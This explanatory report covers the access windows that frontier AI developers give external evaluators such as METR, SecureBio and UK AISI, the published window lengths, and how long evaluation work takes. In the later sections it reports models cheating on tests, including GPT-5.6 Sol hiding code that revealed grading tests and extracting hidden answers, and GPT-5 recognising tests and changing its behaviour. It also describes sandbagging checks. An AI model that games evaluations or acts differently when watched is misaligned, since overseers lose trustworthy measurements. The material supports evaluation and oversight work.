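# Guaranteed minimum access windows for external evaluators of frontier AI models

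## What an access window is and who depends on it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude models. Before releasing one, its developer tests what it could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or work with a dangerous virus, and how it behaves when it acts on its own. Developers increasingly let external evaluators run tests too. These are outside organisations, private or governmental, that test a model or examine the developer's claims about its safety. The access window is the calendar period from the day the evaluator can first use the model to the day access ends or the developer releases the model. An evaluator has a minimum access window when a contract, code or law fixes the shortest permitted length in advance.

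According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A model rarely shows its full ability at the first attempt, so evaluators reword prompts, repeat attempts, train the model further or build a scaffold (software around the model that lets it use tools and act in many steps). Evaluators call this work elicitation.

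How much an evaluator can do in an access window depends partly on the depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and white-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change all of them. Developers sometimes also supply a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, so that testers can measure its capabilities. Deeper access can make up for some lost time because output probabilities, for instance, give a steady estimate from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators typically need more time to make use of deeper access, so a negotiator who gives up days for deeper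 access may leave evaluators too little time to use it.

### Who tests, and for whom

Six evaluators come up again and again in this subject.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how long and complicated a task a model can finish by itself.
- Apollo Research, a private organisation, looks for deception and scheming. It has also raised the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test, which can change its behaviour.
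- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body. It tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, for the ability to act autonomously, for effects on society, and for weak safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is a government body too. It tests models before release and works on measurement methods; CAISI (2026) put a draft of best practices for automated benchmarks out for public comment.
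- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models know and can do in biology.
- Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for studying how models behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted.

Other people rely on what these organisations find. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, outside tests give developers a second assessment of their safeguards, governments early knowledge of new risks, and the public a check on company claims. The public mostly sees the results in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. UK AISI also cautions that the science is too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

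Testing of this kind is recent. In early 2024, a survey of public information found almost no access for outside evaluators before release. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. The survey initially listed only one newer case, in which Google DeepMind gave UK AISI access, and described that access as minimal. A correction added the outside groups that had used a February 2024 checkpoint of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Developers also invited individual experts to probe their models for perhaps ten hours each. The survey treated this as separate from evaluation, in which a specialist team runs tests that took it thousands of hours to build. Because the survey relied on public information, it could have missed private arrangements.

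This has changed quickly since then. UK AISI reported several pre-release tests in its first year, and by January 2026 Charnock and colleagues were describing external results as part of developers' risk assessments before deployment. They found that evaluators still got days of access rather than weeks.

### From a late checkpoint to release

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the developer keeps changing the model until close to launch. Evaluators want a late checkpoint. SecureBio, for example, aims to test versions "as close to their deployment configuration as possible", including tools and safeguards. Outside testing therefore happens in the last weeks before release, when the developer is still finishing its own tests and protections.

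OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this stretch in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest grade in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous abilities. Over the following weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, placed the model in the Critical grade, said its safeguards were sufficient for release and announced that it would be available soon. A new round of red-teaming (adversarial probing for weaknesses) was still under way. The rollout began two days later.

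SecureBio tested the model before its public release. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days, NPR reported, then reduced the scope of its assessment and received four. The two organizations settled that period between themselves, but OpenAI alone decided which threshold the model had crossed, whether the safeguards were good enough, and when to launch. OpenAI did use that power to slow down, but SecureBio could not delay the launch to get more time for its tests.

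Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. Notice helps them find staff and prepare tests, but they can't run those tests until the developer gives them access to the model.

### Three ways to count the days

Saying that evaluators "had a week" with a model can mean several things, and published accounts often don't distinguish between them. The clearest example is GPT-5.5, which SecureBio could use from April 2 to April 9, 2026, a period of eight calendar days, six of them weekdays.

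When a developer closes access before launch, the number of days from first access to release is larger than the number of days of access. For GPT-5.5, the first count runs from April 2 to the launch, although access closed on April 9. It measures how much warning the outside world had and how long the developer had to act on anything the evaluator found. A developer can quote it accurately and still give the impression that more testing took place than did.

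Active testing time is the part of the window the evaluator spent running and analysing tests. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking to the model, roughly one working day each, while colleagues ran automated benchmarks. Evaluators can do very different amounts of work in the same window. Some of the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 worked on it full time, while others did so one to three days a week.

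The number of days an evaluator had with the final checkpoint is the hardest figure to find. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 during its eight days of access. It ran its question-and-answer benchmarks on the later one and held open-ended conversations with both. It had several checkpoints of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the checkpoint described to it as the "representative launch candidate" and for a helpful-only version of that checkpoint. SecureBio assessed the model's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. In that test, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. The result came too late to affect the release, although this matters less because the release was limited.

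UK AISI faced a harder version of the problem with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the safeguards in the final configuration worked. OpenAI responded that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Whatever time UK AISI had spent on earlier versions did not give it what it needed to test the safeguards in the final one.

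Longer windows alone do not solve this. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly over a window of several weeks, so that the version being tested no longer matches the one the developer ships. A developer that promises only a total number of days can still supply an early checkpoint and replace it near the end of the window.

### Why the time is the developer's to give

An unreleased model runs on the developer's computers, and only the developer can open an account on it. In most places no law obliges it to. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often take on external assessments voluntarily, and Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large developers, describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate". NPR reported in September 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluation; the EU's AI Act recommends it to large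 developers. Transformer describes even the government bodies UK AISI and US CAISI, like the private evaluators, as testing before release because the companies allow them to.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) concluded that whoever controls access can in effect veto the scrutiny. A developer can prevent a test without forbidding it by making the access window too short. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down a bad offer gets no access. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

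Confidentiality adds to the imbalance. Evaluators usually work under non-disclosure agreements, and developers have sound reasons to want them, since a tester may learn how to get round a safeguard or pick up design details that a competitor would want. But these agreements can also prevent evaluators from disclosing how little time they had. Anderljung and colleagues wanted policymakers to stop companies from imposing unreasonable terms of this kind. SecureBio sets its own conditions. Developers can review its reports before publication to identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes the length of its access window and says if the access was insufficient, which is about the only pressure a private evaluator can apply.

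The case for a guaranteed minimum is that a developer racing its rivals gains customers and revenue from an early release, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model made easier. The developer's reputation also suffers, and it may face lawsuits, and OpenAI's delays to Astra show that caution can sometimes win. But a company that waits for its testers risks losing ground to one that does not, and a minimum that applied to both would remove that disadvantage. Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed at least six months of external scrutiny for the frontier models of 2023, point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes they attribute in part to a certification rushed to keep up with competitive delivery schedules. The law already required that certification, so the example also shows that a legal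 duty to test does not by itself prevent rushed testing.

### What a promise of time can rest on

An access window is guaranteed only if the developer commits to a minimum length. A commitment to give an evaluator "at least 20 business days" does this, but "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer could grant a single afternoon and still comply.

A floor is then only as strong as whatever stands behind it.

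| Basis of the promise | Whom it binds | What can happen if the developer cuts the time short |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Nobody | The evaluator can complain, if its non-disclosure agreement lets it |
| Contract | The developer that signed, towards one evaluator | The evaluator can use whatever remedy the contract names |
| Voluntary code | Developers that chose to sign | The code's overseers can object; the developer can leave the code |
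| Statute | Every developer the law covers | A regulator or court can impose the penalties in the law |

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge belongs in the first row because NPR describes its steps as voluntary. SecureBio at least had an agreed five days on Astra, but the agreement did not hold. When a launch date is close, a contract with no remedy for lost days offers little more protection than goodwill. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the main example of the third kind. It sets a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations.

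AEF-1 fits none of the rows because it binds the evaluators that adopt it, not developers. Under that standard, too, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, published that figure next to the five days it had agreed with OpenAI, but had no way to make OpenAI provide the other 15.

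## How long evaluators have had with each model

SecureBio agreed to a period of five business days for GPT-6 Astra, which is not unusual. Since September 2024, the published lengths of outside evaluations have ranged from three working days to three weeks.

These figures come from system cards and evaluators' reports, often from a single sentence. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects them for releases up to April 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers who need verified figures to consult the originals. Some entries match a second source. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives the same 15 days for METR's work on those models, and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives the same two weeks. Charnock and colleagues also report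 that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where the table names only miclchen, the figure relies on the compilation's account of system cards and METR's reports, and a negotiator should check the original before using it.

For later releases, METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol without saying how long it lasted, and NPR reported how many days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. The table doesn't include the models that Anthropic and Google released after April 2026, and their absence doesn't indicate how long evaluators had with them.

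| Model and release | Evaluator | First access | Published length | What the length measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Not given; recruiting began August 2022 | None; about 7 months by inference | Start of recruiting to release | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | Not given | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access to one checkpoint | miclchen |
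| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | External red-teamers | Early March 2024 | Early March to late June | Red-teaming period, about 2.5 months of it before release | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | METR | August 28 | 12 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | September 3 | 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not given | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
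| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not given | About a week | Time in which METR did most of the work | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not given | 15 days, or three weeks | Duration of METR's work, by OpenAI's count and by METR's | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | July 10 | Three weeks | Duration of the evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | September 22 | Less than a week | Time to evaluate | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
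| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Not given | Less than a week | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | November 4 | Two weeks | Duration of the evaluation, over two checkpoints | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | Not given; testing began November 13 | 8 days | Testing period | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | Not given | One week | Window that included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
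| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | Not given | 3 working days | Unclear whether access or testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | Not given | One week | Window | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | January 24 | None | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 | 8 days | First to last day of assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26, 2026 (limited release) | METR | Not given | None | – | METR |
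| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | SecureBio | Not given | 4 business days, of 5 agreed | Access before release | NPR |

### What the lengths measure

The two longest periods in the table, for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also the least comparable with the rest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 and give feedback in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not state how long any of them had the model. Red-teamers for GPT-4o used snapshots from different stages of training and continued working for about six weeks after launch. miclchen infers the two and a half months before launch from two dates. A person could have joined in the last two weeks of either period, so neither figure shows how long an organisation like METR would have had to set up and run a suite of tests.

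OpenAI and METR published different lengths for what looks like the same evaluation of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days. METR's report gives "only three weeks", and The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* also describes a three-week evaluation before release. The card does not specify whether it means working days. If it does, the figures agree, since 15 working days is three weeks; otherwise they differ by six days.

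The GPT-5 window is the most useful precedent for anyone asking for 20 business days of access. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. Counting the first day, METR first had access 20 business days before release. This is the longest window in the table among those with a known starting date and a specialist organisation doing the testing. However, METR's evaluation took three of those four weeks, and miclchen notes that it is unclear from public information whether METR still had access on release day. The window is therefore a precedent for early first access, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI gave METR 20 business days of testing.

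METR's published log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what can happen inside a window of "two weeks". METR got an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025. On November 5, it got a version that displayed the model's reasoning traces (the text a model writes while it works towards an answer) and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company. A second checkpoint arrived on November 7. OpenAI answered the most important questions on November 10 and told METR on November 11 that the second checkpoint was the final one. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

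All the results in METR's report date from after the warning about the bug, except where METR clearly refers to the early checkpoint. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its publications, dates the finished report November 19. METR therefore collected its main results in a week at most, and had two days for those in the first draft. Before the warning, METR could still set up its tests, study the early checkpoint and get answers from OpenAI.

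### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing (summarized in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The report remains the best-known evidence that testing periods have shrunk. Its eight sources, who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing raises safety concerns* (2025).

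As OpenAI prepared to release o3, testers had less time and fewer resources than before, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which reported that the launch could come the following week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said that they had turned up dangerous capabilities two months in, long after a window of a few days would have closed. Another person, who knew the testing of o3, said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the new pace "a recipe for disaster". The sources attributed the hurry to competition from companies such as Meta, Google,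 xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The Financial Times also reported two complaints about OpenAI's testing, described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The first was that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had run them only on older, weaker models. These tests need custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the dangerous subject to see how capable it can become. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The second complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

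OpenAI responded in the same article that automated tests had made its process more efficient, which allowed it to shorten the testing period. It described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the models it released. It said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. According to Windows Central, OpenAI also said that it had tested its models and put protections in place against catastrophic risks.

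The system card that OpenAI published with o3 a few days later supports part of this answer. OpenAI ran tests that scale easily throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final set of automated tests on the launch candidates. A developer that works this way does not have to start from nothing in the last week. But the card also cautions that the results are a lower bound on what the models can do, because further elicitation could reveal behaviour not seen in the tests. Automation makes existing tests faster to run, but it helps much less with the open-ended search for a better prompt or scaffold, and outside testers do a good deal of that searching.

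The card is less clear about checkpoints. It states that OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, then says that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also lists early checkpoints among what it gives testers. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether such a checkpoint is nearly identical to the released model without testing both. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months later, gives evaluators a reason to ask to test the released model as well, since OpenAI thought the bug might have affected METR's results.

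The public record is too incomplete to confirm or rule out the eight sources' claim that testers had "just days". METR had 15 days or three weeks with o3, which does not fit the claim if it covers every tester, but it may not. Some of the eight worked inside OpenAI, and the table does not show how long they had. The o3 card also names four other outside evaluators without saying how long they had, so each could have had a few days while METR had longer. METR evidently considered even three weeks short, since it used the word "only".

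The comparison with GPT-4 needs more caution. OpenAI began recruiting experts seven months before the model's launch, so the six-month figure probably covers the whole red-teaming campaign. Comparing it with the few days one team had to evaluate o3 makes the fall in access time look steeper than it was for specialist evaluators. METR's windows were already down to 6 and 12 days in September 2024, seven months before the article appeared.

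Red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before launch. Yet Windows Central cites a separate 2024 report that OpenAI's safety team had little time to test the model, and that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran its tests. Both accounts can be true, because testing can run for weeks on early snapshots and still be rushed at the end, when the release version becomes available.

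### Whether the windows shortened

The fairest way to test for a trend is to follow one evaluator with one developer, because the kind of work stays roughly constant. The longest such series is METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models. METR had 6 days with o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 with GPT-4.5 the following February. Its evaluation of o3 took about twice as long or more, and its evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, but the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took only two. METR's time with OpenAI's models was therefore growing in the month of the Financial Times report. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a republished news article, carries a clarification from April 27, 2025 that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1. Charnock and colleagues also list longer time frames among the recent improvements in access, although they found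 access inconsistent overall.

The drop after GPT-5 may have had a harmless explanation. METR was assessing whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest step beyond a model it had examined three months earlier, and it could reuse much of its earlier approach. AEF-1's figure of 20 business days applies to "substantially novel systems", and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not one. The dates alone don't show whether a shorter window was for a small update or a new generation of models.

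Other pairs show no growth. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Claude Opus 4.6, all within five months. US CAISI had a week with each of the two Opus models. SecureBio went from six weekdays with GPT-5.5 to four with GPT-6 Astra, though two points are too few to show a trend.

Evaluators of the same model also had different amounts of time. For Claude Opus 4.6, US CAISI had one week and UK AISI had 3 working days. Apollo Research received one checkpoint 12 days before launch and a second two days later, but has indicated that it tested for less time than those dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long. miclchen quotes Anthropic describing the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". The differences within the Opus 4.6 launch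 suggest that developers set windows case by case, depending on when a usable checkpoint exists and which evaluator is ready, so evaluators have no particular reason to expect the same window for the next model.

On this evidence, METR's windows lengthened up to the summer of 2025 and most other evaluators' stayed near a week or less, so windows did not shorten steadily after September 2024. The table shows no window longer than 8 days after November 2025, but this does not establish that evaluators have had less time since then. The November window was METR's, and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the length of its access. Because METR had the longest windows, the later figures would look shorter without it even if OpenAI had given it as much time as before.

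### Which windows become public

miclchen included only evaluations with a stated or approximate duration, and warns that many models went through outside testing for which nobody disclosed one. The o3 system card gives an idea of how many are missing. Five outside evaluators tested o3 and o4-mini: METR, Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, as US CAISI was then called. The card describes what each of them tested, and gives a length for METR alone. Four of the five windows for one of the most closely watched releases of 2025 are therefore absent from the card.

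METR's own list has similar gaps. A copy from May 2026 shows 13 reports, ten of them on work done in partnership with a developer. All ten concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the table includes an access length for only six. The table also has one row for Google, with the vaguest length of any, and none for Meta or xAI, so it can't show how much time the industry as a whole gives evaluators.

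A reader can't work out the missing windows from publication dates either, because some of the work behind a report may have been done after the model's release, when any customer could use it. METR's list dates its GPT-4o report August 7, 2024, almost three months after the model's launch, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report April 4, 2025, more than a month after that model's launch.

Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. METR evaluated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its posts. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it made no changes to its conclusions at their request. But METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. The length of an access window could well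 fall under the same restriction.

It is hard to tell which way all this biases the figures. Developers have reason to mention generous windows and leave out short ones, while evaluators have reason to mention short windows because they explain thin results. METR seems to be warning readers in this way when it says that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week and its work on o3 in "only three weeks". Averaging the table would mix the two kinds of disclosure in unknown proportions, so a negotiator can make a stronger case by citing a single dated window, with the same developer and a comparable model, than by quoting a typical length.

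## How to estimate the time an evaluation needs

A negotiator who asks for a particular number of days can point to the windows developers have given before, but also has to show what the days are for. One published starting point is METR's (2024) protocol for testing whether a model can do harm by acting autonomously, which METR wanted a small team with a few million dollars to be able to complete "in around a month". METR's guide to such evaluations adds that the team should already be set up and experienced. The month was a target rather than a measurement, because METR had not yet run a full evaluation under its own elicitation guidelines when it published them.

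### What each step consumes

Before testing starts, the evaluator and developer have to agree on confidentiality and on what data the developer may keep, and the developer has to open accounts. Evaluators usually report time from first access, so there is little evidence on how long this preparation takes. Some of it can continue into the access window. METR got a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with visible reasoning a day after its first access to the model, and without a guarantee that OpenAI would keep no copy of what METR sent. A developer that keeps copies of an evaluator's tasks could train later models on them, and UK AISI lists guarantees against logging among the things it needs.

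The evaluator then fits its scaffold to the model, and a bad fit can hide much of what the model can do. METR measures ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks with known human times (170 of them in November 2025), fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, but METR's preliminary estimate was under an hour in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its coding models. METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison of the two scaffolds during the assessment.

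The first full run of existing tests is the quickest of the technical steps. Before February 2025, UK AISI published an estimate that its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Models now work on much longer tasks, which take longer to run.

The scores from that run mean little until someone has read what the model did. Under METR's protocol, a person reads every run that fell short of full marks and works out why. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) distinguish spurious failures, such as a bug cutting off the task instructions or the model refusing on ethical grounds, from real ones, such as the model reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should correct the spurious failures, which can change the results. When METR read failed runs from an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven faulty tasks, and leaving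 them out raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

Evaluators need to read successful runs too, because models sometimes cheat. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible cheating. METR staff read all 27, confirmed cheating in 14 and scored those as failures.

The time needed to improve elicitation is the hardest to predict because the process is repeated. Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator runs a set of practice tasks, finds the main causes of failure, tries to fix them with prompts, tools or further training, and runs the tasks again. It can stop when it has dealt with every major type of failure, or when it has dealt with the top five and new types keep appearing. It runs the real test set only after this, and corrects any remaining spurious failures, sometimes by rerunning the task.

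Evaluators also need time to repeat tests, because METR found that results can vary a lot between identical runs. If a developer needs to know that a model is below some danger threshold, METR recommends repeating the tests until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it. One round may be enough for a weak model, but a model near the threshold could need many. The most important evaluations are therefore likely to take the longest, and nobody can know in advance which ones they will be.

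Sometimes the existing tests are too easy, and harder ones have to exist before the window opens. In November 2025, METR estimated the limit of its task set by imagining an agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. That agent had a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. METR (2026) later enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR mostly gets its human times by paying contractors to do the tasks, and one attempt at each of those 31 tasks would take at least 248 hours of skilled work. METR (2026) has since used eight open-ended challenges and MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Some of the MirrorCode tasks that current models can finish would take a person weeks.

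The last steps are writing the report and the developer's confidentiality review. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published three business days after it sent OpenAI the draft, but the review can take far longer. The assessment window for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lasted four weeks, and METR published the report on May 19, about nine weeks after the window closed. That report covered four companies, so it is a poor guide to how long a report on one model takes, but it shows why a contract should not leave the review open-ended.

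Several of these steps can overlap. The evaluator can send its questions to the developer on the first day and test while it waits for answers. Staff can read early transcripts while later runs continue. UK AISI writes its methods, elicitation plans and draft reports before it gets the model, so little besides the results is missing when testing starts. Other steps have to happen in order. The evaluator can't read a run before it finishes, fix a failure before finding its cause, or get results for the final checkpoint before that checkpoint exists.

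### What METR did with its weeks on GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is the best documented case of a longer window. METR had 20 business days before release and used 17 of them to reach the preliminary findings it gave OpenAI on August 1, 2025. METR's remaining work and OpenAI's review had to fit into the other three, because the finished report has the same date as the launch, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

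OpenAI's system card describes much of what METR did in that time. METR ran its task set and measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. It also sorted failures by cause and identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and that METR was confident the model was unable to do. These tasks mattered because they showed that GPT-5, though nearing the limit of the task set, had not reached it.

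METR also checked whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. An automated monitor reviewed 789 runs with visible reasoning and found no clear evidence of it. Staff who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested, in one case naming the exact task, and sometimes changed its approach as a result. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the automated review also caught many cases of cheating.

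Some questions about a model can't be settled by testing it from outside, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no internal tools or elicitation techniques that would drastically improve performance, and no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR waited three business days for the most important answers. It had no independent check on them and took them as true. The checklist saves time only if the developer answers honestly and early.

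Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published report leaves out, including details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context on the August 1 report. He said none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

METR was able to conclude in three weeks that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the particular dangers METR had tested for. But METR called its conclusions tentative, and a rough measurement was enough only because GPT-5 was well short of dangerous ability. For models closer to the danger level, METR expected to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including more fine-tuning and more targeted tests. Three weeks is probably too short to evaluate such a model.

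### Why GPT-5.6 Sol had three time horizons

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on analysis after the tests have run. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

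The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

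Seven months earlier, counting the cheating runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as successes had raised its time horizon by only about an hour and had not changed METR's conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest time-horizon estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other models of its day, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

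A longer window might have narrowed the range. METR blamed the cheating for the uncertainty and did not say it had run out of time, but it thought that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. With more time, an evaluator could reword the instructions, close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. This would not have made a figure of 270 hours trustworthy, because that is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

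### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Some dangerous behaviour is rare enough for a short test to miss it by luck. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1 run in 1,000. A single run misses it with probability 0.999, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs 0.999ⁿ to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

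For rare behaviour, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer.

The number of days this takes depends on the length of each run and on the rate limit, which is the developer's cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an account can process per minute. The table below assumes a hypothetical limit of 1 million tokens per minute, used around the clock, and 20,000 tokens for a short conversation. The other two run lengths come from METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which the model gained only modestly from going beyond 5 million tokens and METR set the maximum at 32 million.

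| Behaviour occurs in | Runs needed | At 20,000 tokens a run | At 5 million tokens a run | At 32 million tokens a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 6 minutes | 1 day | 7 days |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 hour | 10 days | 67 days |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 hours | 104 days | 666 days |

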